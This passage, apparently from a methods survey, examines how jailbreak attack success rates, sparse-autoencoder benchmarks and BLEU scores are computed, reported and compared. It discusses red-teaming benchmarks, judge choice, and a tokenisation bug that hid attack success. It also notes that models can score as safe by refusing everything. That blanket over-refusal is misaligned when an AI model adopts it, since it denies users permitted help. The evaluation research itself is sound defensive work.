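Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose the judge for *JailbreakBench* by comparing six candidates on 200 responses that three experts had labelled. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful goal, which exposes models that get a good safety score by refusing everything.

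Early evidence of use is encouraging but mixed. Within two months of the first release, they could name six papers that used the list of goals, two that used the stored results and one that used the judge's instructions. Two papers that share only the list of goals have the same denominator, but their success rates still aren't comparable if they use different judges or numbers of attempts.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of uptake. It cites nine earlier frameworks, including Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, but notes that new studies often use their own code instead. It suggests that judging is the easiest part to standardise, so its collection of judges can also be used as a separate package. The package reproduces the settings of earlier papers and shows a warning when a user changes them.

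The same paper has the clearest evidence that shared code can change a safety result. Correcting errors in how existing software converted text into tokens raised measured attack success by "up to 28%" on some models, with the same model, requests and attack method. A defence tested with the faulty code would therefore have looked safer than it was. The 28% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Starting from 50%, a relative increase would give 64%, while a rise of 28 percentage points would give 78%.

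A model's output may vary even under settings that should make it repeatable. Software often runs several prompts together to save time, which can slightly change the model's calculations. For Llama 3.1 8B, standard code reproduced the response from a separate run only 19% of the time, and *AdversariaLLM*'s code raised that to 71%. Two groups using the same judge and formula could therefore still score different responses.

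In interpretability, *SAEBench* provides eight evaluations of sparse autoencoders and keeps their scores separate, because a single combined score would hide the trade-offs. The Matryoshka design came first on five of the eight but did slightly worse on the traditional comparison of fidelity and number of active features. A researcher who reported only that comparison would have missed the design's advantages.

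One *SAEBench* finding also reversed between versions. In the December 2024 release, a basic type of autoencoder seemed relatively free of a fault in which one feature takes over part of another's function. After the team improved its training method, that type showed the fault most severely. The team thinks the earlier result arose because many features in the original autoencoders never activated. The *SAEBench* website keeps both sets of results as separate releases, so readers can tell which one a paper used.

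The available evidence for these safety and interpretability tools mostly concerns early users and corrected errors. A better test would have two groups independently score the same system and compare results. The ARC-Challenge figures happen to allow this comparison for two language models. An easier check is to run two programs on the same stored outputs. Lucas and colleagues checked 18 metric implementations in their own tool this way, against established libraries. Such a check can find bugs, but it can't show that the reference library's formula suits the purpose.

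### When a library spreads a doubtful formula

A popular library can spread a bad choice much faster than a single paper. By default, SacreBLEU pools the counts from all sentences before dividing, which gives a ratio of means. Cavalin and colleagues infer that about 210 of the papers they surveyed used the pooled version because it was their software's default. Only one paper averaged the scores of individual sentences.

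A single faulty sentence can distort a pooled BLEU score. When Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, the system's BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the extra tokens inflated the denominator. In an average over 1,000 sentence scores, one sentence could have changed the result by at most 0.1 points.

Cavalin and colleagues want researchers to stop pooling. Their main evidence is that averaged sentence scores agree better with human judges, but the unexplained gap between their ordinary and resampled pooled scores makes that result hard to rely on. Pooling also isn't clearly wrong, since a user might want to know that a system sometimes produces 10,000 words of nonsense.

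The dispute over explained variance is more worrying, because two shared tools, *SAEBench* and SAELens, had both adopted the per-token formula that one researcher considered a bug.

Defenders of shared code can reply that a questionable formula at least affects everyone in the same way. If every paper had used the per-token formula, Heimersheim's clustering comparison would not have mixed two definitions. The developers can also correct a shared formula in one place instead of in hundreds of private scripts.

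The first part of that reply holds for comparisons that use the same version of the code. The second is only partly true. A correction reaches only people who update their software, and the COMET case shows that some won't know they are using an old version. A correction also doesn't change scores that have already been published. When EleutherAI changed how its harness scored MMLU, Hugging Face had to start rerunning its leaderboard. A version string is therefore most useful just after a correction, when old and new scores circulate under the same name.

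### What reporting rules ask for

Reporting rules are easier to adopt than shared code because researchers can keep their own methods as long as they describe them, but the rules depend on researchers choosing to comply. Since October 2017, a widely used BLEU script has displayed a warning that its scores are unlikely to be comparable between research groups. Marie and colleagues found that researchers often used it anyway. SacreBLEU handles the reference translations itself, which seems more promising than asking researchers to be careful.

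Marie and colleagues also proposed a simple score for the credibility of a translation paper, with one point for each of these:

- It uses a better metric than BLEU, or human ratings.
- It tests whether differences are statistically significant.
- It doesn't copy scores, or copies only those that a standard tool makes comparable.
- It compares systems built and tested on the same data, where the claim requires this.

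The average score of the surveyed papers got worse over time. The papers came out before the rules, so the decline isn't due to researchers breaking them. But earlier work had already described all four problems, so the decline does show that general awareness of good practice hadn't been enough.

For language models, Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation code, the full prompts and the method used to extract answers. They also call for a common reporting checklist, which they say the field lacks.

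Legal duties may eventually add some pressure. According to Lucas and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their evaluation metrics and results in detail. Those duties won't apply before December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so nobody can measure compliance yet. Even then, a company could document its metric thoroughly and still use a different denominator from every competitor.

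An attack success rate would need a longer version string than BLEU does. The string would have to identify the set of goals, the number of attempts at each goal, the rule for combining attempts, the judge and its version, the limit on response length, and how unreadable responses are handled. If one of these is missing, a reader may be unable to tell whether two rates measure the same quantity.

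### One definition, several definitions or the underlying results

Suppose researchers test an AI system on four harmful goals, with three attempts at each:

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | Failure | Success |
| B | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| C | Unreadable | Success | Unreadable |
| D | Failure | Unreadable | Failure |

These 12 results support at least five different headline numbers:

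| Definition | Score |
|---|---|
| Goals with at least one success | 50% |
| Success rate among readable attempts, averaged over goals | 42% |
| Successes among all readable attempts | 33% |
| Successes among all attempts | 25% |
| Goals with a success every time | 0% |

If the whole field used one of these definitions, papers would be easy to compare. A shared definition works best when most people want to know the same thing, and less well for attack success rates, because the number of attempts that matters depends on how a company releases its model.

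Reporting results under several definitions shows how much the choice matters. Researchers in BigScience, a large collaborative project, did something similar with prompts. Their software could run many versions of a prompt for the same test, and Biderman and colleagues say that most of the project's papers reported the whole distribution of scores.

A range alone can hide a clear result, though. Suppose one system scores 20%, 30% and 40% under three definitions, and another scores 25%, 35% and 45%. The second is five points ahead under every definition, but the overlapping ranges could suggest that the systems are hard to separate. Researchers should therefore label each score with its definition. They also have to choose which definitions to include, so the range may leave out the one a reader needs.

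Publishing the table of individual results avoids that problem. A reader with item-level data can compute all five scores, as well as any devised after the study came out. METR used such data to test many versions of its time horizon without running the models again. Item-level data also lets readers check whether a difference between two systems could be due to chance. Marie and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with a copied score, because the translations behind it are missing.

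Existing software can already record individual results. EleutherAI's harness can save every response and its score. JailbreakBench stores each prompt, response and verdict, plus the total number of queries and the number needed for the first success. If an attack on one goal used 30 queries and first succeeded on the fifth, a reader who wants a limit of four can count that goal as a failure. But readers can't tell from the record whether an attack that failed in all 30 queries would have succeeded with more.

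The most serious drawback of publication may be that developers can train on test questions and answers once they are public, even by accident. This risk is real, since OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified. Chao and colleagues note that many safety researchers have also been reluctant to release successful attack prompts because others could misuse them, but they published their own, partly so that developers could use them to train safer models.

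Privacy matters when a test uses medical records, legal files or employees' messages. Lucas and colleagues point out that European data-protection law requires a formal agreement before an organisation sends personal data to an outside company for processing. Removing names may not protect someone's privacy if a model's response repeats other details about them.

Storage is a smaller problem for most studies. At two kilobytes each, the 240,000 responses that Chouldechova and colleagues collected per model would take up about half a gigabyte, which is easy to host. Some records are much larger. *AdversariaLLM* keeps the full input to the model at every step of an attack, which for some methods includes a vector for each token. A vector of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, takes about 2,000 times the space of a four-byte token ID.

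Researchers can avoid many of these problems by publishing only part of the record. A list of anonymous item numbers, categories and verdicts reveals no questions, prompts or personal details, and readers could compute every score in the example above from it. But they couldn't apply a different judge without the responses. In jailbreak studies, changing the judge can reverse a ranking, so the responses may be both the most useful part of the record and the riskiest to publish.
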